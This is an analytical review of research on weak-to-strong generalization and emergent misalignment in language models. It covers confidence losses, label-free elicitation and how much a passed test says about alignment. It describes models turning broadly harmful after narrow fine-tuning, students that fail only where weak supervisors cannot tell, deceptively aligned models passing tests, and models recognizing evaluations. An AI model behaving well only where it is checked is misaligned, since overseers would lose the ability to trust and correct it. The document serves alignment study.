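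In a separate set of six artificial tasks, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread further on tasks the model had learned well. The relationship weakened but remained after they controlled for how thoroughly each model had learned the misaligned answer in its training domain. They suggest that a model uses the same internal computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing that computation in one domain changes it in the others. If language models work similarly, better pretraining could strengthen both effects without the model having to choose between concepts.

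### What happens as training continues

The Bayesian version of the one-mechanism view makes a more distinctive prediction that, with longer training, gains from weak labels should fade, while emergent misalignment rises early and then levels off.

In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, when a large student was paired with a much smaller supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors instead of memorizing labels. On language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Stopping according to the weak labels, which a developer could do in practice, gained only about five of those points. In reward modelling, stopping at the peak in true accuracy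 raised PGR by about five points.

More examples and longer training can have different effects. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, a student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples did little better than its supervisor. A student trained on 20,000 became almost perfectly accurate, then lost some of that gain with longer training.

More training data eventually removes the student's advantage over its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained language models on the outputs of smaller teachers, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. The students outperformed their teachers only when data were limited. With enough data, a student's loss rose again until it matched its teacher's.

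Emergent misalignment shows no comparable decline. Zhang and colleagues found that in most cases it grew roughly logarithmically as training loss fell, with some fluctuations. Misalignment also increased during training in the reinforcement-learning experiments with o3-mini, though later checkpoints were less coherent. Both results fit the prediction that more bad data won't remove the broad behaviour, but neither study was designed to test whether that behaviour would fade after much longer training.

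The timing is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each run that ended in emergent misalignment, they identified the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure copies did not differ significantly. On average, the models had already learned 93% of the coding behaviour by then. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level at step 8, when its general alignment had barely changed, and then became sharply more misaligned.

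Models learned to write insecure code before they became generally hostile. If training had selected "harmful everywhere", the two behaviours should have appeared together. Students trained on weak labels show the opposite order, moving towards the true answers before they learn the supervisor's particular errors. A one-mechanism explanation of both effects has to account for this difference.

The broad concept may have been present but too weak to show, as in some of Soligo and colleagues' apparently narrow models. The method for finding safe checkpoints could also make the onset look late, because a slow, steady rise takes time to become statistically significant. Claims of a sudden onset also need caution. *An Emergent Mirage* found an abrupt change in the direction of weight updates at about step 200 of one training phase, but not in later phases. Such changes didn't consistently track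 misaligned answers.

The order also depends on the training data. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 38.6% of the task learning on average. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study that used examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. Examples about medicine or security led to 2–17% misaligned answers, while examples of insecure code led to none. By this measure, medical advice brings out general harm more easily than insecure code does, so the one-mechanism view would predict the earlier misalignment. The similarity view predicts it too, because medical advice is closer to the test's questions about human safety.

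A lower learning rate has much the same effect as stopping early. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that clearly reduced misalignment at a similar training loss. Both results can hold because a model can write insecure code reliably while its training loss is still falling, so equal task performance doesn't imply equal loss.

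The different effects of longer training are also weak evidence for a common mechanism, because they have a simpler explanation. The longer a model trains, the more closely its outputs match its training data, so it copies more mistakes from weak labels and becomes more harmful when trained on harmful data. The order in which the narrow and broad behaviours appear is a better test, but the results so far are mixed.

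| What changes | Effect | Prediction of the one-mechanism view | Observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Weak-to-strong gain | Rises if the truth becomes more salient relative to imitation | PGR rises on language tasks, falls on chess and stays low in reward modelling |
| Larger model | Emergent misalignment | Rises if general harm becomes more salient relative to narrow harm | Stronger in some models above 200 billion parameters; no consistent trend below |
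| More pretraining | Weak-to-strong gain | Appears once the model represents the task | Almost absent at early checkpoints, then rises and levels off |
| More pretraining | Emergent misalignment | Appears once the model has a broad concept of harm | **No measurement across checkpoints** |
| More examples of the intended concept in pretraining | Weak-to-strong gain | Rises | **No direct measurement** |
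| More misaligned examples in pretraining | Emergent misalignment | Spreads further | In an artificial language, roughly doubles on a hard task and barely changes on an easy one |
| Longer training | Weak-to-strong gain | Fades | Often fades within one epoch |
| Longer training | Emergent misalignment | Rises early, then levels off | Appears early with medical advice and after most task learning with insecure code |
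| Much longer training | Emergent misalignment | Doesn't fade | **No measurement** |

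## What training for confidence amplifies

Students that train for longer on weak labels tend to copy more of their supervisor's errors. The best-known attempt to prevent this is the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues used to help the student learn what its supervisor was trying to teach without learning the supervisor's mistakes. It trains the student partly on its own answers. This raised accuracy a great deal on some tasks, but it also strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, which would be a problem if that answer were bad.

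### How the confidence loss works

In naive fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task, the target for each question is the weak label, which is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes". The confidence loss replaces this target with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · (weak label) + α · (student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1)

The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. It then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The table shows the target for one of the largest students when the weak label is 0.3, meaning the supervisor leans towards "no".

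| Point in training | α | Target if the student leans "yes" | Target if the student leans "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 6.7% | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.150 |
| 20% onwards | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Naive fine-tuning would pull this down towards 0.3, but the confidence loss at full strength pushes it up towards 0.825. When α is above 0.5, the target is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own prediction, whatever the label. Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0, the target at full strength would be 0.75.

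The formula has no term for truth, so rounding treats a lucky guess, a common prejudice and real knowledge the same way. The loss only adds confidence where the student and supervisor agree. When they disagree, the loss helps if the student is right more often than the supervisor and does harm otherwise.

### Large gains and some losses

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many tasks, the student recovered almost all of the strong model's performance. It also agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, it matched the true answers more often than the supervisor's.

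The loss also reduced overfitting. For students much larger than their supervisors, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points under naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss. The loss also helped little, or did harm, when the student and supervisor were close in size, and on tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. We would expect this if the benefit depends on the student leaning toward better answers than its supervisor gives. EleutherAI's replication, which used smaller models, found the loss's advantage much less certain.

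Burns and colleagues also tried a gentler version, in which the target comes from multiplying the student's and supervisor's probabilities. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.6, the target for "yes" is

(0.3 · 0.6) / (0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 0.4) ≈ 0.39

The student therefore overrides the label only when it is more confident. In preliminary experiments, this version beat naive fine-tuning on two tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss, which lets even a slight preference override the label.

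### What limits the amplification

A student that learns from its own predictions could drift into giving the same answer to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch of training examples, so that exactly half of the predictions became 1 and half became 0. In a batch with predictions of 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the first two would become 0, even though rounding at 0.5 would make them 1.

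This rule makes sense only because the researchers had balanced the classes. When the classes are unequal, they recommend estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions. Canavan and colleagues point out that someone who wants a model to detect malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. If 99% were harmless, a half-and-half split would treat almost half of them as malicious.

The batch rule blocks "always answer yes", but not every bad concept. If the student had learned to give the opposite of every true answer, half of its answers would still be "yes". A student that imitated its supervisor would also pass, since the supervisor's answers are roughly balanced. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models and tasks, though it helped a lot in a few.

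Raising α gradually gives the labels more influence, because they largely control early training. With a weak label of 0.3, the target stays below 0.5 whichever side of the threshold the student is on, until α reaches about 0.29. For the largest students, this happens 7.6% of the way through training. A label of 0 can pull the student across the threshold until 13.3% of the way through. With 10,000 weak labels, two passes through the data and batches of 32, that 13.3% would be about 83 steps, or nearly 2,700 labels.

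The loss therefore amplifies whatever the student tends to predict after this early period. By then, a few thousand labels may have moved those predictions considerably away from the concept that was most salient after pretraining.

The labels also keep some influence afterwards. They make up at least a quarter of every target, and what the student learns from one question can change which answer it prefers on another. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring agreement with weak labels on separate examples, which favours versions of the student that have stayed closer to the supervisor.

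### Selecting labels without a supervisor

The label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that give a high value of

score = *w* · Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label *y*ᵢ from the others. The weight *w* starts at 50. Contradictions are simple logical errors, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

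The search begins with random labels on about eight examples. At each step, it labels or relabels one example, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad starting point.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
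3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Marking 2 and 4 as true involves no contradiction, but neither does marking 1 and 3 as true. The logical rules can't choose between these labellings, so the choice depends on the model's idea of harmlessness. Suppose that it predicts each label with probability 0.95 under the sensible labelling and 0.90 under the reversed one. These numbers are invented. The scores are then

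sensible: 50 · 4 ln 0.95 ≈ −10.3

reversed: 50 · 4 ln 0.90 ≈ −21.1

The method selects the sensible labelling. If the reversed labelling were easier for a model to predict, the method would select that one instead, and there would be no contradictions to reveal the mistake.

The model's own concepts were good enough for the tasks in the paper. A Llama model fine-tuned on its own labels checked mathematical solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the model reached 68.0% after training on its own labels and 65.5% after training on labels from human workers.

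In another test, the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong. The search gradually corrected them, and accuracy fell only moderately. That's reassuring when the model's dominant concept is the right one, but it also suggests that a few correct examples at the start wouldn't do much to steer the search away from a wrong concept.

When the wanted concept isn't salient, as with the poems about the sun, the search still produces labels. These labels presumably reflect some other idea of what makes a poem good, and the score alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

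Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why label-free methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, and they show that several such methods search for high coherence either exactly or approximately. In their framework, the weight on a set of answers π with coherence χ(π) is proportional to

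2^(β · χ(π))

where a larger β concentrates more of the weight on the most coherent answers. If one set is 2 bits more coherent than another, it has 4 times the weight at β = 1 and 256 times the weight at β = 4. This is amplification in a very literal sense, because β multiplies the leader's advantage whatever the answers are.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision in these methods comes from pretraining. Their guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. The guarantee compares the worst cases of different ways of favouring simple answers, so it doesn't imply that the most coherent answers are true.

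### Trusting the student only where it knows the answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025) uses the student's own answers more cautiously. It trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When this estimate is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

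Unlike the confidence loss, this method checks the student's answers against the correct ones. The researchers do this on a separate dataset to train the estimate, so the method works only if the student's judgement of its own knowledge carries over to the new task.

The paper compares this approach with naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension.

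| Supervisor and task | PGR, naive fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The selective method did best in every case, though it had the advantage of correct labels from another dataset. The student's own answers seem to matter. Without the part of the method that identifies what the student knows, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor fell to 21.1%, about the same as with naive fine-tuning.

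The BoolQ results are the most informative about amplification. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss left the student at 62.2% accuracy, below the supervisor's 64.9%. With the better supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled PGR. The student's pretraining was the same in both cases, so its most salient concepts can't by themselves explain why the loss hurt in one and helped in the other. The better labels probably improved the student's predictions before the loss began to reinforce them, although a difference of a few points on one task is limited evidence.

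### Confidence where the supervisor is unsure

A student can become more accurate overall and still make confident mistakes on questions where its supervisor can't help. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure how often this happens. For pairs of replies to the same prompt, they calculate a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly a model prefers the reply that people preferred. They then find the share of the student's errors in which

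- the student's score is below 0.25, so it confidently prefers the wrong reply
- the supervisor's score is between 0.25 and 0.75, so it is unsure.

They call this "blind-spot deception", though it measures only confidence and doesn't require any intention to deceive.

The team trained Llama models in four ways on each of two datasets. The supervisor learned from human preferences through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the student then learned from the supervisor's preferences through either method. In seven of the eight cases, between 0.2% and 16.2% of the student's errors were of this kind. In the eighth, where both models learned through reinforcement learning, the share was 45.7%.

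The best predictor was the variance of the student's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.929. Leaving out the extreme case lowered the correlation only to 0.893. The team suggests that high variance could be an early warning of confident errors, but it treats the result as exploratory because there were only eight cases.

Some of this correlation follows from the definition. If a student's scores centre on 0.5, the cutoff of 0.25 is about 2.1 standard deviations below the centre at the lowest variance in the study, so few scores can fall below it. At the highest variance, it is only about 0.8 standard deviations below. A student with widely spread scores will therefore make more confident errors unless something makes it confident only when it is right.

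The student's variance doesn't fully explain these errors, and where the supervisor was unsure also mattered. On one dataset, the share of these errors was 16.2% when the supervisor was trained with supervised fine-tuning and 7.3% when it was trained with reinforcement learning, even though the student's variance was higher with reinforcement learning.

Osooli and colleagues didn't test a confidence loss. Such a loss would probably spread the student's scores out, since it is designed to push predictions towards 0 and 1. It might still reduce the total number of errors, so a developer would need to know both how many errors remain and how confident the student is in them.

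### The amplifier argument

If fine-tuning brings out the model's most salient concept, as the one-mechanism view holds, and confidence training strengthens whatever the student already favours, then all these methods should make a good dominant concept more effective but a bad one more harmful. The bad concept could be a malicious persona or simply imitation of the supervisor.

This could happen when the student has learned to predict its supervisor's labels. Suppose the right answer is "yes" but the weak label gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3. The student also leans toward "no", so the confidence loss lowers its target to 0.075. Naive fine-tuning would also have taught the student the supervisor's mistake, but with a target of 0.3, so the confidence loss teaches it to make that mistake with more certainty.

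Burns and colleagues came close to testing this when they put the weak label in the prompt. In that setup, average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. But a student that copies every label has a PGR of zero however confident it is, so PGR couldn't measure whether the loss had made the student more confident in the errors it copied.

The problem could be worse with human supervisors, whose mistakes are easier for a model to predict.

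Nobody seems to have tested the argument with a harmful dominant concept, although a less well-known study may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues, whose label-free methods tended to find political leaning or toxicity when the prompt asked for something else. One of these methods feeds a model's own predictions back to it as examples over several rounds. The results support the claim that self-training can strengthen an unwanted concept, but they involve a wrong way of sorting statements rather than a malicious character.

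They also tried two remedies. One was to train several predictors, in the hope that at least one would predict the truth. The other was to add correct labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, to steer the method away from irrelevant features. Both helped, but not reliably.

One objection is that researchers proposed the confidence loss for classification, not for shaping conduct. Its rounding step needs a short list of possible answers, and Burns and colleagues say the batch rule is practical only with a small number of classes. An open-ended answer about ruling the world can't be rounded in an equivalent way. A classifier also doesn't become harmful by being very sure which replies are harmful.

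That reply is correct about the loss, but a classifier can shape a model's behavior if developers use it as a reward model. Burns and colleagues hope to use elicited concepts this way, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has already done so with its label-free method. The researchers had the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant through reinforcement learning. A wrong idea of harmlessness in the labels could have affected everything the assistant did.

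On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A separate reward model used in Anthropic's production work did the scoring, so the assistant wasn't just being graded by the standard it was trained to meet. This is evidence that the dominant idea of good behaviour in at least one pretrained model was close to what its developers wanted. It doesn't show what would happen if the same procedure started from a model that had already been trained on insecure code, where the most easily predicted labels might be different.

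## What weak-to-strong success says about a model's alignment

Weak-to-strong experiments show that a strong model can learn to give certain right answers from labels full of mistakes. Alignment also depends on what the model does with the knowledge behind those answers. The experiments therefore don't show that the model would adopt its supervisor's values, or that a few thousand flawed judgements would be enough to align a model with values people can't state precisely, even if it represents those values well.

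Burns and colleagues more modestly hope to elicit particular abilities from a very capable base model, such as judging whether a statement is true, an action endangers people or some code contains a back door. Developers could turn such an ability into a reward model and use it to train an assistant, or consult it directly. The first assistant aligned in this way would do research on aligning more capable systems. In this plan, weak-to-strong training provides a way to judge behaviour, and later steps have to make the assistant behave well.

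### Right answers and good conduct

PGR measures accuracy on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. A model that can tell safe code from unsafe code has the knowledge it needs to write either. Some of the 22 language tasks concerned ethics, but a model that correctly labels actions as right or wrong won't necessarily do what is right. Conduct can change separately from knowledge, as when steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts more often without increasing its factual errors.

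Burns and colleagues draw a related distinction between truthfulness (the model's statements are true) and honesty (the model reports what it believes). Experimenters can check truthfulness when they know the answer. On questions that no person can answer, they would have to rely on the model's honesty, which PGR doesn't measure.

Turning the elicited knowledge into a reward model creates another problem. Even a very accurate reward model could be a poor training target, because the assistant's training searches for answers that score well. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model misjudges only one answer in 1,000 but gives that answer the highest possible score. An assistant that picks the best-scoring of 1,000 random candidates will pick a misjudged one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Burns and colleagues judged their reward models by accuracy alone and didn't study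 what happens when an assistant is trained on them.

The choice of tasks also matters. Weak labels worked best on language tasks that pretraining probably covers well, and worst in reward modelling. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) reports even less success from training language models directly on a weak supervisor's preferences between replies. Students trained by the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors were less accurate than those supervisors, and better supervisors didn't consistently produce a gain.

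If the salience of latent concepts explains both weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment, a high performance gap recovered (PGR) shows that the intended concept was dominant in that test. It doesn't show which concept would dominate on another task or after different training. The same mechanism could also bring out a harmful concept, so evidence that it works well doesn't by itself suggest that its results will be good.

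### What Burns and colleagues assume

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be easier than the real problem of humans supervising stronger models. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students in the experiments had no similar practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them. That trend could reverse with human supervisors, and the gains could then almost disappear, as they did when the prompt contained the weak label. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise today's strongest models to test how serious this problem is.

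The other difference is that pretraining may have included the answers, whereas a superhuman model might have knowledge that no person has written down. The image experiment partly avoids this problem. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the images correctly, and the stronger of its two students reached 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was about 41%. But people can recognize the objects in these images too, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

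The researchers also list six assumptions behind their alignment plan. Three of them bear directly on whether weak-to-strong success is evidence of alignment:

- Base models are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. It could get a high PGR as easily as an aligned model. The assumption covers only base models, so it offers no assurance about a model that has already been through reinforcement learning.
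- The wanted concepts are natural to the model. "True" and "what well-informed people would conclude" agree on every question that people can settle, so correct human labels can't distinguish them. Developers would have to hope that the first is easier to elicit.
- Elicited concepts withstand optimization, or the plan needs only a small amount of it. The reward-model example above shows what could happen otherwise.

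The other three concern the wider plan. Progress must be gradual enough that moderately superhuman models can help before much more capable ones arrive. The first models able to automate alignment research must be only moderately superhuman, perhaps no more than four orders of magnitude ahead of their supervisors in effective compute. Finally, developers must be able to align such a model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

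Burns and colleagues don't take these assumptions for granted, and they call for research to test them. Unlike the more tempting conclusion, their plan also doesn't depend on a model recovering human values as a whole.

### Students that fail where the supervisor can't tell

A student might behave well on cases its supervisor understands and badly on cases the supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong deception" and looked for it in settings where a second goal competed with the supervisor's.

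The supervisor's goal was harmlessness. Each example consisted of a prompt and two replies, and the model had to prefer the harmless one. The researchers used 4,000 examples to train the supervisor, 4,000 for its weak labels and 4,000 for testing. They then trained students in three ways:

1. on the weak labels alone
2. on the weak labels, with an extra reward for preferring the harmful reply whenever the student already leaned that way
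3. on the weak labels and 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, a goal that can conflict with harmlessness.

A "lost" answer is one that the first student gets right but a student with a competing goal gets wrong. The researchers count a model as knowing an answer if its confidence in that answer is at least 0.75 after training on correct labels. Their deception score is

(lost answers that the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't) / (all lost answers)

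In the reward-modelling experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose as students became more capable relative to their supervisors. Training models directly on preferences produced similar patterns, including in Mistral-7B and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The score can be positive even if the student doesn't target the supervisor's weaknesses. If 30% of the answers were known only to the strong model and losses were random, the score would average about 0.3. Yang and colleagues partly address this. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the score rose faster than the share of answers known only to the strong model as students became more capable, particularly with the extra reward for harmful answers. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

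There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Let *w* be the supervisor's confidence in the harmless reply. When a student leans towards the harmful reply, the extra reward, which has a weight of 0.5, changes the confidence that minimizes its training loss to

*w* / (1 + 0.5)

If *w* is 0.9, this is 0.6, so training pushes the student back across 0.5 to the harmless side. If *w* is 0.6, this is 0.4, and the student can remain on the harmful side. The dividing line is *w* = 0.75, which is also the researchers' main threshold for whether the supervisor knows the answer. So their training objective can keep the student at a harmful answer only where, by their definition, the supervisor doesn't know the right one.

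This calculation describes single training examples in the reward-modelling task, whereas the scores come from new examples. It also doesn't apply to the helpfulness data. But there is a more general reason to expect the same pattern. The supervisor's labels push the student towards harmlessness least where the supervisor is unsure or wrong, so a competing goal should overturn those answers first, even if the student has no information about where its supervisor is weak.

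The score also doesn't show that the student itself knew the answers it lost, because a separate copy of the strong model, trained on correct labels, determined what counted as known. The student, trained on weak labels, may have been much less sure of those answers.

Keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was both correct and confident didn't reduce the deception scores. The researchers suggest that students might infer the supervisor's weaknesses from the kinds of examples it provides. Another possibility is that the filtered data taught the student too little about the difficult cases. Training through an intermediate model consistently lowered the scores but didn't eliminate the problem.

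Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once because of the cost, and that they used only offline methods, in which the model trains on existing replies instead of generating its own. They also found signs of the same pattern without a competing goal, but couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. Osooli and colleagues later extended the work to reinforcement learning.

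These objections weaken the claim that students deceive their supervisors, but the errors would be a problem whatever caused them. People who check only the cases they understand would see good behaviour and miss the failures elsewhere. High overall accuracy could also hide this pattern.

### Does trustworthiness carry over?

Accuracy is only one of the properties that developers want a student to learn. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four others, using a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million:

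- fairness, measured by how differently the model predicted high incomes for men and women in census data
- robustness to unusual styles, such as film reviews with Shakespearean vocabulary
- robustness to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make the model fail
- privacy, measured by how much of the text of its training emails an attacker could extract from the model.

For each property, they used a training method designed to improve it, such as a penalty for unequal predictions. They tested three setups, applying the method to neither the supervisor nor the student, only to the supervisor, or to both. The table shows where the student surpassed its supervisor and followed the expected trend towards the ceiling model.

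| Models given the extra training | Fairness | Unusual styles | Adversarial inputs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Without extra training for the student, only the two kinds of robustness improved from supervisor to student. Both are forms of accuracy on difficult inputs, so these gains are close to ordinary weak-to-strong generalization. A fairer supervisor produced a fairer student, but the student didn't surpass it. On adversarial inputs, extra training raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%, and the student no longer surpassed it.

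Privacy was the clearest failure. With privacy training only for the supervisor, the share of text that an attacker could extract from it fell from 18% to 14%, but the student's share fell only from 45% to 44%. Training both models for privacy brought the student's share down to 26%, still well above the supervisor's. This isn't surprising, because larger models memorize more and the student trained on different emails, which the supervisor's privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

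The improvement in fairness is harder to interpret because the study didn't include a student that had fairness training while its supervisor had none. The gain may therefore have come from the student's own training and not from the weak labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the trends also held for other pairs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, although the adversarial result disappeared with a 70-million-parameter supervisor. These models are tiny by current standards, but the results give little reason to assume that a student will acquire every good property of its supervisor along with the task.

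### Evidence that good conduct generalizes

Most of the evidence for the more hopeful view comes from outside weak-to-strong experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes "emergent re-alignment", in which a small amount of good data reverses broad misalignment. After training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment on the researchers' tests. Even harmless data unrelated to alignment could reverse the effect.

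Two hundred examples can't teach a model good conduct from scratch, so the good character must still have been available. The insecure-code dataset was 30 times as large, at 6,000 examples, but fewer might have been enough to cause misalignment, so the difference in size doesn't show that the good character is much more salient than the bad one. GPT-4o had also been through assistant training, so the 200 examples may have restored a character that developers had already worked hard to train. We can therefore infer little from this result about which character would dominate in a base model.

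A model that passes the tests may still not have fully recovered. In *Conditional misalignment*, some misaligned answers returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data. If a small dataset can restore good behavior, another might undo it.

Some researchers are more encouraged by how assistants behave in everyday use. According to several arguments about AI risk in 2022, capabilities would generalize more easily than good values because values would take longer to specify. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, is a counterexample. It behaves as though it cares about human values in a surprisingly wide range of situations, including some far from its training, and sometimes in ways its developers didn't intend. Many of assistants' faults, such as being too agreeable, also look like exaggerated human traits rather than something alien.

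This evidence is more directly relevant to alignment than PGR, because it concerns how models behave. It also fits the view that one mechanism explains both weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment, since pretraining text contains many decent characters and assistant training may make one of them dominant. If the effects of narrow training on bad behavior can spread to other behavior, the effects of narrow training on good behavior plausibly can too.

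Critics reply that other assistants have generalized in strange ways, including GPT-4o and Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They also object that people could still judge most of the good behaviour, so it is weak evidence about models whose work no person can check. Newer models may recognize when someone is testing them, which makes good conduct in a test harder to interpret. Long reinforcement learning could also give a model goals that its original character didn't have. The evidence from ordinary conduct still counts, but these objections limit how far it extends.

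Better training methods may help weak labels work in unfamiliar conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* introduces RAVEN, which learns how much to rely on each of several weak supervisors while the student trains. The paper reports that RAVEN beats alternative methods by more than 30% on tasks outside the original distribution, and that it gives more weight to the more accurate supervisors. Its experiments include images, text and preference data. However, these results only measure performance on tasks that researchers can score.

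### How much confidence success should add

The value of a successful weak-to-strong test depends on how often a badly aligned model would also pass it. Suppose we initially give a model a 50% chance of behaving well on work that nobody can check. A model that would behave well passes the test 95% of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 80% of the time. These numbers are invented. After a success, the chance of good behaviour is

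(0.5 · 0.95) / (0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.80) ≈ 54%

The success has added only about four percentage points, because a capable model can usually learn the task regardless of how it would later use that knowledge.

The result changes if we assume that base models have no long-term goals. A model would then go wrong mainly because training had brought out the wrong concept, a failure that a weak-to-strong test is better at detecting. If a model with the wrong concept passed only 30% of the time, a success would raise the chance of good behaviour from 50% to about 76%. That figure also depends on whether the wanted concept is natural to the model, whether it survives further optimization, and whether the test resembles the work that people can't check.

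A failed test can tell us more than a passed one. With the original numbers, a failure would lower the chance of good behaviour from 50% to 20%, because a model that would behave well rarely fails. We should therefore probably give more weight to the poor results in reward modelling than to the good results on language tasks.

Weak-to-strong success is much better evidence for the narrower claim that flawed labels can produce a useful classifier when the student already represents the subject well. Such a classifier could help people supervise other models, provided they also test it on cases chosen to fool it.

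## Experiments that would test both results under one design

No published study appears to have produced weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment in the same models, so comparisons between the two are confounded by differences in model, task, training method and scoring. Four experiments could remove most of these differences with existing methods, but researchers would first have to decide how to measure salience.

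### Measuring salience before fine-tuning

No result can count against the one-mechanism view if researchers infer salience from the outcome. A defender can always say that the model learned the more salient concept, whether a student beats its supervisor or copies it and whether or not harmful behavior spreads to other subjects.

To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure *m* that they take before fine-tuning and use in both experiments. The view then makes two predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

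gain from weak labels rises with *m*(truth) − *m*(supervisor imitation)

spread of harm rises with *m*(general harm) − *m*(narrow harm)

Both rivals matter because even a very salient concept can lose to a more salient one. The table shows what four candidate measures would predict.

| Measure | Larger gain from weak labels if | Wider spread of harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | a probe reads the true answers better than the supervisor's labels | a probe recognizes harm in general better than harm in one subject |
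| Few-shot accuracy | a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt bring out true answers | a few bad answers in the prompt bring out harm on other subjects |
| Loss reduction per size of change | a small change towards the truth fits the weak labels better than an equal change towards imitation | a small broad change fits the bad data better than an equal narrow one |
| Distance in activations | no clear prediction | the test questions lie close to the training requests |

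Probe accuracy has the best record with weak labels, but it may not work for harm. If a model clearly represents both "harmful" and "medical", a probe can probably recognize "harmful and medical" almost perfectly. "Harmful" and "harmful and medical" would then both score close to 100%, and the difference between their scores would predict nothing.

Few-shot accuracy may already have failed once, because insecure code in a prompt produced no misaligned answers in the study that Schreiber and Goldstein cite.

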